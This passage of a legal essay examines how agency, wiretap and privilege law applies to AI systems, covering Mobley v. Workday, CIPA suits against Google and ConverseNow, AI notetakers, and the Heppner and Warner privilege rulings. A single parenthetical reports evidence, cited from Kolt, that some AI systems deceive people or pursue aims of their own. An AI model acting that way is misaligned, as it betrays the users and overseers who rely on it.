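Under this approach, users would not have to honour a purchase far outside their instructions, and sellers could rely on a purchase that reasonably appeared to be authorised.

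Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, arrives at agency by eliminating the alternatives. Other writers have compared AI systems to products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons". Lior argues that all these comparisons leave a human in control who has to pay because the AI can't. Lior would make that human, as principal, strictly liable for accidents, as an employer is for staff, because the principal is best placed to prevent harm and insure against it. But Lior's AI agent has no rights or duties, and Lior even describes AI systems as instruments. Between a user and an injured person, the outcome is much the same as under a strict version of the tool rule.

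Kolt, more cautiously, uses agency law only to identify problems and does not ask courts to apply it to software. Desai and Riedl likewise use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. Adopting agency law wholesale for AI agents therefore has less support than one might expect from the number of articles on the subject.

The strongest argument against treating an AI agent as a legal agent is that deployers could use agency law to escape responsibility. A principal doesn't have to honour an act outside the agent's actual and apparent authority, and is less likely to be liable for the wrongs of an agent it doesn't control. This is tolerable when the agent is human, because the injured person can still sue the agent. Software can't be sued, so the loss stays with the injured person. Matthew Oliver, also quoted by Kolt, warns that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the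 AI programs they operate". Simon Chesterman similarly objects that agency stops being useful just when the speed and autonomy of AI cause the most trouble.

Agency law also depends on agents who care what happens to them. A broker who cheats a client may lose the commission, the client and the licence. Software doesn't value money or freedom by default, and Kolt thinks it would be dangerous to change that, because an AI agent with its own finances would have its own conflicts of interest. Besides, many failures come from incompetence, which no penalty on the software would cure. (Kolt does cite growing evidence that some AI systems deceive people or pursue aims of their own, so bad motives may not stay a purely human problem.)

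The objections seem decisive in disputes with counterparties, where the tool rule is simpler and gives every claimant someone to sue, and the law of mistake already deals with the worst unexpected results. Agency law is more useful for deciding what a user may expect from the vendor. A vendor can promise that its assistant will interpret instructions sensibly and won't favour the vendor's partners, and a legislature can require this. Neither approach depends on treating the software as having agreed to these duties.

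### When the vendor is the agent

Most of these difficulties disappear if the supposed agent is the vendor and not its software. A vendor is a legal person, so it can agree to act for a customer, owe duties and pay damages.

The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants on Workday's platform. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he was rejected every time, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, under three federal statutes that prohibit employment discrimination on grounds including race, age and disability.

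These statutes are aimed mainly at employers. Law and the Workplace, an employment law blog, notes that Mobley did not claim that Workday was one, so he needed another way to bring it within the law. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him try again. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statutes, supported his second attempt. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC argued, among other things, that Workday functioned as an employment agency because it rejected or advanced candidates before referring them to employers.

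In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the main claims. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court reasoned that Workday was not an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it a traditional employer's task, deciding which candidates to reject and which to advance.

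Delegation is a sensible test for whether a software vendor is an employer's agent. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an employer's agent when the employer uses one to sort applications, because the employer still does the choosing. Workday allegedly supplied the software and also did the choosing. The ruling also prevents a gap in liability, in which the employer blames the software and the vendor says it wasn't the employer.

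It is less clear that Workday would meet the Restatement's definition, which requires the principal to have a right of control. An employer may know little about how a vendor's system ranks people and have no power to change it. But the court was interpreting discrimination statutes, and as in *Meridian*, the purpose of the rule affects who counts. *Mobley* does not show that Workday could sign contracts for its customers. An eavesdropping case over Google's software on Verizon's customer service calls also raised the question of whether a vendor was its customer's agent.

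Air Canada tried to use the agent classification to avoid paying, but in *Mobley*, calling the vendor an agent adds a company that may have to pay and doesn't excuse the employers.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Chang puts the number of applications involved at about 1.1 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the main question is whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants, meaning that it disadvantages them, even unintentionally. Workday can later argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a single case.

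In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact claims, but the order didn't end private lawsuits such as Mobley's. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination statute allows such claims by employees but not by job applicants. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected the argument. On June 22, 2026, she also let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, but granted other parts of Workday's motion. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the alleged link to California was enough for those claims because Workday designs and runs its screening tools there.

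At the stage of these rulings, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The rulings therefore do not establish that Workday discriminated against anyone, or even that it was the employers' agent.

A user could try the same argument against the vendor of the shopping assistant that passed over the $425 offer. If the vendor offers to shop for her, takes her instructions and runs the software on its own computers, it has arguably agreed to act on her behalf. It would then itself owe her loyalty and could not keep a secret commission on the $450 sale. The vendor would answer that it only supplied a tool, which she operated herself. Its terms of service probably support that answer, but a relationship can be agency even if the terms call it something else. The vendor would be safer telling her about the commission before she buys,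 because a principal who knowingly agrees to a conflict of interest can't later complain about it.

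## When an AI answers a company's phone, is its maker eavesdropping?

Workday didn't want to be its customers' agent, but a voice AI vendor has good reason to want that role. A vendor that acts only for the business whose phone it answers can claim to be on that business's side of the call, while one that is an outsider may be eavesdropping on every call its software handles.

Most of the lawsuits on this question are in California. A typical one is *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Eliza Taylor telephoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and credit card details, believing that Domino's was the only other party on the call. According to her complaint, the call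 had gone to the computers of ConverseNow, whose voice assistants take orders for more than a thousand stores in 43 states. In January 2025 Taylor sued ConverseNow, but not Domino's.

### What does California's law prohibit?

Taylor relied on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA). Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent to an interception is generally enough, as Bleicher and Landis explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026), so Domino's consent alone could have been enough. CIPA, however, requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, including the caller.

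Section 631 of CIPA prohibits four things:

1. Intentionally tapping a telephone line or making an unauthorised connection to it.
2. Willfully reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties.
3. Using or passing on information obtained in either of these ways.
4. Helping someone else to do any of this.

The fourth prohibition extends the legal risk to deployers. If the company that provides the hotel's voice AI is eavesdropping on guests, the hotel may be liable for helping it.

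Courts exempt the parties to a conversation from section 631 because, as the court explained in *Rogers v. Ulrich*, nobody on a call is surprised that the other side is listening. The hotel is therefore exempt on its own calls, and its vendor wants the exemption to cover it too.

Section 632 prohibits using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication without everyone's consent. A conversation is confidential if one of the participants reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Being a party to the conversation is no defence under this section. Section 632.7 applies a similar rule to mobile and cordless telephone calls, even if they are not confidential.

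Under CIPA, a person can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss, whichever is greater, even if they lost nothing. If a hotel chain's voice AI takes 10,000 calls without valid consent, the exposure is $50 million. Callers might argue that each call violated both section 631 and section 632 and ask for $100 million, though a court could well refuse to count the same call twice. ConverseNow advertises that it processes "millions of live conversations each month". If 1% of one million calls came from Californians who hadn't consented, its exposure would grow by $50 million a month. Few companies would want to risk that much before a jury, so even a doubtful claim can be worth settling.

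### Tape recorder or second listener?

Judges disagree about when a vendor shares its customer's exemption. Their two main tests come from cases about websites.

In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the weight-loss company Noom used software from a vendor, FullStory, to record website visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling so that it could replay each visit. FullStory kept the recordings on its own servers, but the claimants did not allege that it used them for its own purposes. The judge compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers* and treated FullStory as an extension of Noom. Under this extension test, a vendor is not an outsider if its software serves only the company that uses it.

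The best argument for the extension test is that the law shouldn't treat renting a machine more harshly than owning one. A hotel that records its calls on a device in its back office doesn't violate section 631. If it pays another company to store the same recordings without looking at them, its guests lose little additional privacy. CIPA is also a criminal statute, which is a reason for caution in applying it to an ordinary way of buying software.

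*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) concerned similar recording software on an insurance website. The judge adopted the capability test, under which a vendor is an outsider if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge relied mainly on the wording of section 631, whose second clause prohibits learning what people say and whose third prohibits using it. If vendors became outsiders only by using what they learned, the third clause would be redundant. The judge also pointed out that in *Ribas v. Clark* the Supreme Court of California found it enough that there was an unannounced second listener, and never considered what the person listening on the extension telephone intended to do with the information.

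The capability test also has a practical advantage. A caller can read a vendor's privacy policy but can't find out what happened to a particular recording until a lawsuit forces the vendor to disclose its records. If callers had to allege actual use in detail, vendors could defeat many claims by being vague about what they do with recordings.

However, the argument from the wording is weaker than it looks. It is a good reason not to require use, but section 631 doesn't mention capability either, and the court in *Ribas* didn't consider what the listener could do. Taken literally, the argument leads to a third approach, under which any company legally separate from the parties is an outsider. Some judges have adopted that approach, for example in *Saleh v. Nike* (2021). But it would treat nearly every company that stores a business's calls as an eavesdropper, even if the storage is harmless.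 The capability test is a compromise between the other two approaches, so its results matter more than whether it follows the text.

### Google on the line to Verizon

*Ambriz v. Google* is the leading case on voice AI, and Google has won once and lost once. Google's Cloud Contact Center AI provides a "virtual agent" that talks to people who call a company's customer service. When a human employee takes over, the software stays on the line, transcribes the conversation as it happens and suggests replies. Misael Ambriz, a Californian who had called Verizon, sued Google in October 2023. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), Ambriz sought statutory damages for other callers too.

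Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim on June 20, 2024, in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She relied on an exemption in Section 631(b) rather than on either test. It covers telephone companies, and their "officers, employees or agents", when they listen to operate the company's services. Ambriz's lawyer had conceded that Verizon was a telephone company. According to Lin, the complaint itself described Google as Verizon's agent, since Google represented Verizon to callers with Verizon's assent and under its control. Ambriz replied that the exemption covered only listening necessary to the service, but Lin found no such requirement in the statute. She doubted that Ambriz could fix the claim but allowed another attempt.

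The following month, Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday*. Agent status protected Google because section 631(b) exempts agents, but it exposed Workday to liability under the employment statutes, which cover agents.

Other callers joined the amended claim against Google. They had telephoned Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, none of which is a telephone company. On February 10, 2025, Lin refused to dismiss the case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) lists four defences that she rejected:

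- **Google only supplied a tool.** Lin applied the capability test. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer gave permission, and she inferred from this that it had the technical ability to do so.
- **The software is not a "person".** Google argued that the callers were really accusing its software, which the statute doesn't cover. Lin answered that Google is a corporation, that a corporation is legally a person, and that it had acted through its technology.
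- **Google did not intercept anything in transit.** The callers had alleged that the software transcribed and analysed their words in real time, which was enough.
- **Mobile calls don't use a wire, line or cable.** The statute also covers telephone "instruments", and Lin held that a smartphone has a telephone component.

Her answer about the "person" is sound, and it rests on the same reasoning that made Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's words. But combined with the rules on contracts, it leads to the strange result that a voice AI can act for two companies on the same call. A price it quotes is the act of the business that deployed it, such as Home Depot, while listening to the caller's reply may be the act of the vendor, such as Google.

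Neither ZwillGen nor Goodwin (2025) mentions the exemption for telephone companies in summarising the second order. The most likely explanation is that the amended complaint mostly avoided it. MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* reports that Google defended itself as a service provider to Home Depot, GoDaddy and Hulu, with no reference to Verizon. Ambriz also had a separate claim over the Verizon calls under section 637.5, which protects subscribers of cable and satellite television companies against monitoring in their homes. Lin accepted for the time being that the provider was such a company. This may not be the full explanation, because FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* counts the Verizon calls among those behind the section 631 claims.

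If the first order is still good law on this point, a vendor may be exposed to liability when it answers calls for Home Depot but not when it uses the same software to answer calls for Verizon. That distinction makes little sense as privacy policy, since the caller loses the same amount of privacy either way.

The dispute has since moved on to consent. In June, MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reported Google's argument that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon all told callers that outside service providers recorded and assisted with calls. Google says it requires every customer to make this disclosure. If Google is right about consent, it will win under either test. The callers replied in August that Google can't derive its consent from other companies' policies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026).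 Google responded on September 10, in the latest known filing (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026). More than three years after the first complaint, the parties are apparently still arguing over whether the allegations are sufficient.

### Pizza and credit cards

On August 11, 2025, Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and refused to dismiss Taylor's case against ConverseNow. Taylor could probably also have satisfied the extension test, because ConverseNow said in its privacy policy that it used the information it collected to improve its "ordering platform, advertisements, products, and services", and described on its website a system that learned from every call. *Ambriz* is better authority for the view that capability alone is enough, because Google denied using the calls to train its models and the callers did not allege that it had.

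ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the conversation, since the call went to its servers and Taylor never reached Domino's. Google could not make that argument about calls with human employees. An eavesdropper normally listens to two other people, but Taylor was the only person on her call. Illston replied that Taylor had dialled Domino's, heard a greeting from Domino's and thought throughout that she was talking to Domino's.

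This is a fair description of what the caller believed, but it doesn't fully resolve the difficulty. Suppose Domino's had hired an outside call centre, whose employee answered "Thank you for calling Domino's" and took the order. Few people would call that employee a wiretapper, even though the call centre could remember the conversation and use it. The stronger reason for treating ConverseNow differently is that it allegedly used what callers said in a product it sells to other restaurants. But that reason depends on actual use of the conversations, so it supports the extension test better than the test Illston chose.

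She made clear that capability decides only whether the vendor is an outsider, and that a claimant must still show that the vendor intended to intercept the call. Taylor's allegations were enough because ConverseNow had tailored its product to Domino's telephone system, so it could hardly have recorded her by accident.

In response to the section 632 claim, ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Taylor's main concern was her credit card information. Illston agreed with earlier rulings that a call in which someone gives personal and financial information may be confidential, and distinguished *Swarts v. Home Depot*, in which a customer had used an online chat to ask about products and orders. On this approach, a guest who reads a card number to the hotel's voice AI may have a claim under section 632, though a guest who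 only asks about check-in times may not have one.

On November 17, 2025, another federal court in California reached a similar result in *Valencia v. Invoca*, refusing to dismiss a CIPA claim over call-centre software that allegedly recorded people who telephoned one of Invoca's corporate clients (Holland & Knight, 2026). Some judges demand very little of claimants. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a case about calls to the bank Capital One, a federal judge in Washington State relied partly on the absence of evidence that Amazon's service was "incapable of using the data for any other purpose". A vendor can rarely prove such a negative before the parties exchange evidence, though the claimant in *Gladstone* had at least quoted terms that let Amazon use the content to improve its AI.

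General accusations are not always enough for a caller's claim to proceed. The caller's lawyers usually have to find a document showing what the vendor can do with the conversations, and vendors tend to publish such documents. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a judge who favoured the capability test first dismissed a claim about chat software because nothing in the complaint showed that Salesforce could do more with the messages than pass them to its customer. The claimants then added a description of how Salesforce trained its AI models on the messages, and the judge let the case continue.

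The newest complaints follow this advice. Bleicher and Landis describe *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which a woman called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice AI made by SoundHound. She quotes SoundHound's privacy policy to show that the company uses conversations to improve its services. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but argues that this did not tell her an AI company would receive her words and use them for itself.

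### What has anyone proved?

So far, the rulings in *Ambriz*, *Taylor* and *Valencia*, like those against Workday, have only allowed the cases to continue. None establishes that a vendor misused a call or owes anyone $5,000.

Proof can be much harder, as in *Gutierrez v. Converse*. A customer who had used the chat on the shoe company's website sued Converse, claiming it had helped Salesforce, which supplied the chat software, to eavesdrop. This case reached the stage at which both sides produce evidence, and Converse won without a trial. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld that result in July 2025. The customer had no evidence that Salesforce had read her messages, or tried to read them, while they were in transit.

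The court's decision did not settle which of the two tests applies. It also helps voice AI vendors less than it helps companies that merely carry or store messages. A voice AI has to turn the caller's words into text and work out a reply during the call, so the vendor can't easily say that it only held the data. The vendor could still argue that automatic processing is not "reading" or "learning" if no human ever sees the transcript. Lin's reasoning about Google acting through its technology makes that argument harder to make, and ConverseNow could not rely fully on the argument because its staff allegedly listened to some calls to help with complicated orders.

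In *Thomas v. Papa John's*, also from 2025, the claimant accused the pizza chain of eavesdropping on visitors to its own website. The Ninth Circuit held that a party can't eavesdrop on its own conversation. Claimants therefore have to sue the vendor, as Taylor did, or accuse the deployer of helping the vendor. The decision doesn't settle whether the vendor is an outsider.

In federal court, claimants must also show that they suffered a concrete harm, a requirement called standing. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, a third Ninth Circuit decision from 2025, a woman sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap statute because Microsoft's software had recorded her visit to a pet-supply website. The court held that a violation of the statute was not enough by itself, and that the recording revealed nothing private enough to resemble the harms that judges have traditionally recognised. In July 2026 a judge in California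 dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about Google's AI features in Gmail and other services, for lack of standing. Bleicher and Landis explain that the claimants had not identified any personal information that the AI actually accessed.

Taylor's credit card number probably gives her a stronger argument for standing than someone who browsed for dog food. Standing also limits only federal courts. Thompson sued SoundHound in a California state court and made no federal claim, which Bleicher and Landis think was meant to keep the case there. *Popa* may therefore move some of these lawsuits to state court without ending them.

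Federal wiretap law gives some vendors a further defence. The Wiretap Act excludes equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. On January 13, 2026, a court in Illinois applied this exception in the defendants' favour in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a case about AI analysis of calls to a dental company. CIPA has no identical exception. Its nearest equivalent is the exemption for telephone companies addressed in the first *Ambriz* order, which also depends on who runs the telephone service. A telephone provider that adds AI to its own lines may therefore be safer than an AI company that connects to another provider's, although callers would notice no difference.

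### Has the legislature or a higher court stepped in?

Companies have complained for years that plaintiffs use the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a law about telephone taps, against ordinary business software. An early version of a California bill, SB 690, would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main prohibitions.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much narrower version on September 30, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), the law ends private lawsuits over websites and apps under CIPA's pen-register provisions. A pen register logs whom someone contacts but not what they say. Rijo reports in *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit* (2026) that from 2027 only the state's attorney general can bring such claims, and that the change also affects pending cases.

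The law leaves sections 631 and 632 as they were, so Taylor and the callers in *Ambriz* can continue their lawsuits. Newsom also asked legislators to revisit other parts of CIPA. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, take this as a clear reference to the wiretap provision. But Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* describes the request as being about website tracking claims, which legislators could address without changing anything for voice AI.

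No appellate court appears to have chosen between the extension and capability tests. Holland & Knight saw no bright-line rules in May 2026. Because CIPA is a state statute, the Supreme Court of California has final authority over its meaning. Until that court decides, federal trial judges have to predict its ruling, and the result of a case may depend on which judge hears it.

### Is capability a sensible line?

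Google told Lin that its contracts prohibited it from using the calls without its customers' permission. As National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) explains, Lin held that a prohibition did not change what Google was able to do. She also treated the terms as evidence that Google could use the calls, writing that "it would be illogical for Google to grant itself the conditional right" to do something it couldn't do.

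A good argument for ignoring such contracts is that the caller isn't a party to them, usually can't enforce them and will probably never hear about a breach. Google and Home Depot could also change the terms without asking callers. Similarly, the lawyer on the extension in *Ribas* would still have been an unannounced listener even if the lawyer had promised the wife not to repeat the conversation.

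But nearly every company that handles readable text or sound on its own computers has the technical ability to use it. If that ability is enough, the capability test hardly differs from the rule that treats every separate company as an outsider, which Illston found less helpful. The test also gives vendors no legal reason to promise never to train on calls, since a vendor that makes that promise has the same legal status as one that improves its product by training on all of them.

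A more sensible test would be whether the vendor has kept any right to use the conversation for itself. Judges could apply it early in a case, because the answer is in the contract, and callers wouldn't have to guess what happened on the vendor's servers. Google would still have lost at this stage, since its terms let it use the data if a customer agreed. A vendor whose contract bars any such use would be an instrument unless the caller had reason to think it was breaking its promise. The wording of section 631 supports this test no better than it supports the capability test, and it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the harm is in the listening itself. But it would give vendors a reason to write stricter contracts.

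### How could a vendor become an instrument again?

The vendor of the hotel's voice AI could satisfy the extension test by no longer using guests' calls for its own purposes, but to satisfy the capability test it would have to make itself unable to use them that way. No court has ruled on most of these changes, so the table gives probable results.

| Change | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
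| The vendor stops training on calls but keeps the right to do so | Instrument | Outsider |
| The contract forbids any use except to serve the hotel | Instrument | Probably an outsider if it can still read the calls |
| The vendor also deletes all sound and text when the call ends | Instrument | Uncertain |
| The software runs on the hotel's own computers, and the vendor has no access | Instrument | Instrument |

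The last change is the safest because the vendor receives nothing. It is also expensive, because the hotel would have to run and maintain the software and probably an AI model too. If the hotel's system still sent each transcript to a model maker, the same question would arise about that company. Deleting everything at the end of the call is cheaper and makes later training on the call impossible, but a strict judge could object that the vendor was still able to copy the words during the call.

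None of these changes would protect the hotel itself from liability. Even if the vendor is only an instrument, section 632 prohibits the hotel from recording a confidential call without the guest's consent, just as it would if the hotel used a tape recorder.

Asking for consent is simpler and works under both sections. A better notice than the one Thompson heard would tell callers at the start that an AI is answering, which company supplies it, and whether that company keeps the call or uses it to improve its products. Callers who object can then hang up before giving their card number. Businesses may prefer vaguer notices because some callers will hang up.

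In the hotel booking, only the guest's AI assistant would hear the notice. If it stayed on the call, the hotel would argue that the guest had consented through her assistant, just as she accepted the room through it. That argument is a reasonable extension of the rule in UETA, but UETA concerns transactions, and a judge might want better evidence that a person had agreed to let a stranger listen.

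## When a user brings an AI along, is it a tool or a third party?

In the lawsuits against Google and ConverseNow, the business that answered the telephone had chosen the AI. Other people can also bring an AI into a conversation. Office workers use AI notetakers to transcribe video meetings, and people in legal trouble tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a lawyer. These users have agreed to the AI's presence, but courts have to decide whether it is a tool or a third party in relation to everyone else, such as a colleague who didn't know about the transcript or a prosecutor who wants to read the chat.

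### The notetaker in the meeting

Otter.ai sells a notetaker, a bot that joins and transcribes meetings on Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet. The company had more than 25 million users worldwide, according to the August 2025 complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai*.

If the host has no Otter account, Otter's bot requests permission to join and record from the host but from nobody else, according to the complaint as quoted by National Law Review. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting service, the bot can allegedly join without anyone's explicit consent, eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports. Users can turn on a setting that emails the other participants a warning beforehand, but it is off by default. Michigan Public (2025) reports that people have complained on Reddit about Otter joining meetings automatically through workplace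 calendars.

Justin Brewer, who did not use Otter, sued the company because someone else's Otter bot had recorded a call he was on. His case is now one of four that make up *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, in a federal court in California. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the claimants allege that Otter also takes screenshots, creates voiceprints to identify speakers across meetings, and trains its AI on the recordings and transcripts. Otter's privacy policy leaves customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties".

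Otter argued that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. This is partly reasonable, since a participant who takes shorthand is not eavesdropping, and neither is the company that made her notebook. But unlike the notebook company, Otter gets a copy of the notes.

On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping claims continue. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the claimants had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including to develop its models. If that is true, Otter fails both the extension test and the capability test, so the ruling offers little guidance on a vendor that keeps nothing for itself. Lee decided only that the allegations, if true, would support the claim, although Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins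 the Meeting* (2026) describes her as having held that Otter was an eavesdropper.

The federal claim looked weaker, because under the Wiretap Act the account holder's consent is normally enough. But consent is no defense if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). Lee found this theory plausible too, according to O'Connell in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. Bleicher and Landis note that the crime or tort has to be independent of the interception. If courts apply that requirement loosely enough that training a model on the conversation satisfies it, one participant's consent will protect very few vendors that train on calls.

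Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had gained unauthorised access to participants' computers. O'Connell reports that the claimants had not alleged the kind of loss those claims require. Lee also dismissed the claims for invasion of privacy, except one from a claimant who had described a call with a medical provider. According to Clifford Chance, it wasn't enough to call a conversation "private" or "sensitive" without describing its substance. So a claimant has to reveal something about a private conversation in a public document to sue over it. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the claimants may amend their complaint.

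Lee also accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping someone's private conversations without consent is a real injury. The users in *Thele v. Google* had failed on this point the month before, but they could have switched the AI features off, while Brewer had no such setting.

A lawsuit from July 2026, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, concerns a notetaker without a visible bot. Granola's software records sound from its user's own microphone and speakers, and the company allegedly advertises that other participants won't know. Bleicher and Landis report that users can choose to turn on a chat message or a video watermark. Technically, Granola is closer than Otter's bot to a tape recorder on a participant's desk. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, Granola uses anonymised data from free and business accounts to improve its models unless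 the user opts out. The other participants can't opt out for themselves.

A notetaker can also keep recording after people have left. Clifford Chance describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whose employer dismissed her in a remote meeting in February 2025. The notetaker Fireflies.ai sent her a transcript that covered what her colleagues said after she had left, including a hope that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She has sued for sex discrimination. If the notetaker was hers, nobody still in the meeting had chosen it, and she could hardly consent to the recording of a conversation she was no longer in.

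### Users who chose the software

Grace Lau and Christopher Karwowski installed Avast's browser extension to stop others from tracking them online. They later alleged that its owner, Gen Digital, used it to intercept their communications with search engines. In *Karwowski v. Gen Digital, Inc* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld Judge Rita Lin's dismissal of their wiretapping claims.

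The users argued that the extension was a known party to their browsing but that Gen Digital was not. The court found no facts in the complaint to support this distinction. The users had called themselves "Gen Digital and Avast's users" and had admitted that the extension might have to send some website names to Gen Digital's servers for checking. In 2020 the same court had refused to treat Facebook as a party when it secretly copied the browsing of people who had logged out and had no reason to think that Facebook was still involved.

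This is a harsh result for people who wanted protection from tracking and were allegedly tracked more. On appeal, they made better arguments, saying that Gen Digital was a party only to the parts of their communications that the extension needed, and that they had consented to nothing more. The court refused to consider either argument because they hadn't raised it before Lin. Both matter for AI assistants, which have to read a web page to act on it, though their vendors may not need to keep a copy. The decision is not a precedent, so another user can still make these arguments.

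*Otter* and *Karwowski* are consistent if a vendor can be a party in relation to its own user and an outsider in relation to everyone else. Neither court put it this way, and the Ninth Circuit didn't discuss whether the search engines had agreed to anything.

### How disclosure ends legal secrecy

People who type secrets into chatbots have also chosen their AI, but an opponent may want to read what they wrote. In the United States, two rules can stop the opponent from reading it.

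Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, so that clients can speak frankly. A client who voluntarily shares such a communication with a third party generally waives the privilege. If a woman forwards her lawyer's letter to a friend, her opponent can probably demand to see it.

Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, such as notes on the evidence or a draft argument. It exists to let one side prepare without the other seeing its work, so disclosure waives the protection only if the material goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one. The woman could show her draft argument to the same friend and still keep it from her opponent.

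### Heppner and Warner

Two federal judges applied these rules to chatbots on the same day, February 10, 2026.

Prosecutors in New York had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers hadn't suggested this, but some of what he typed came from them, and he later shared the results with them.

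Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents, and explained why a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on what users typed and to disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question, but Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. If they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyers' agent. (The Restatement would not call any software an agent, so this is a loose comparison.)

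Heppner had waived any privilege over the information from the lawyers by typing it into the chatbot, Rakoff wrote. Rakoff treated Claude and Anthropic like "any other third party". In his view, work-product protection had never applied, because neither a lawyer nor anyone acting at a lawyer's request had prepared the documents.

In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination without a lawyer. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand because it came after the deadline and the information was barely relevant if at all. He also found that the information was Warner's work product, and that she had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT, since doing so did not give the material to an adversary. He called ChatGPT and similar programs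 "tools, not persons", although he acknowledged that they might have human administrators. He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would destroy work-product protection for almost anyone who drafts with modern software.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Did the user have a lawyer? | Yes, but the lawyer had not told him to use AI | No |
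| Main dispute | Privilege and work product | Work product |
| Whose preparation counts as work product? | A lawyer's, or that of someone acting at a lawyer's request | The litigant's own, too |
| What disclosure did the judge treat as a waiver? | Of privilege, to any third party | Of work product, to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one |

Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) treats the rulings as applying existing principles to different facts. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using public AI tools waives work-product protection. Sidley is closer to the truth on waiver, because Rakoff decided that Heppner's documents were not work product and so didn't have to decide whether Heppner had waived that protection.

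Even under Patti's test, Heppner would have had a harder case than Warner, because his adversary was the government and Anthropic had reserved the right to give users' data to government authorities. Warner's opponent was a company that had no obvious way to get her chats from OpenAI.

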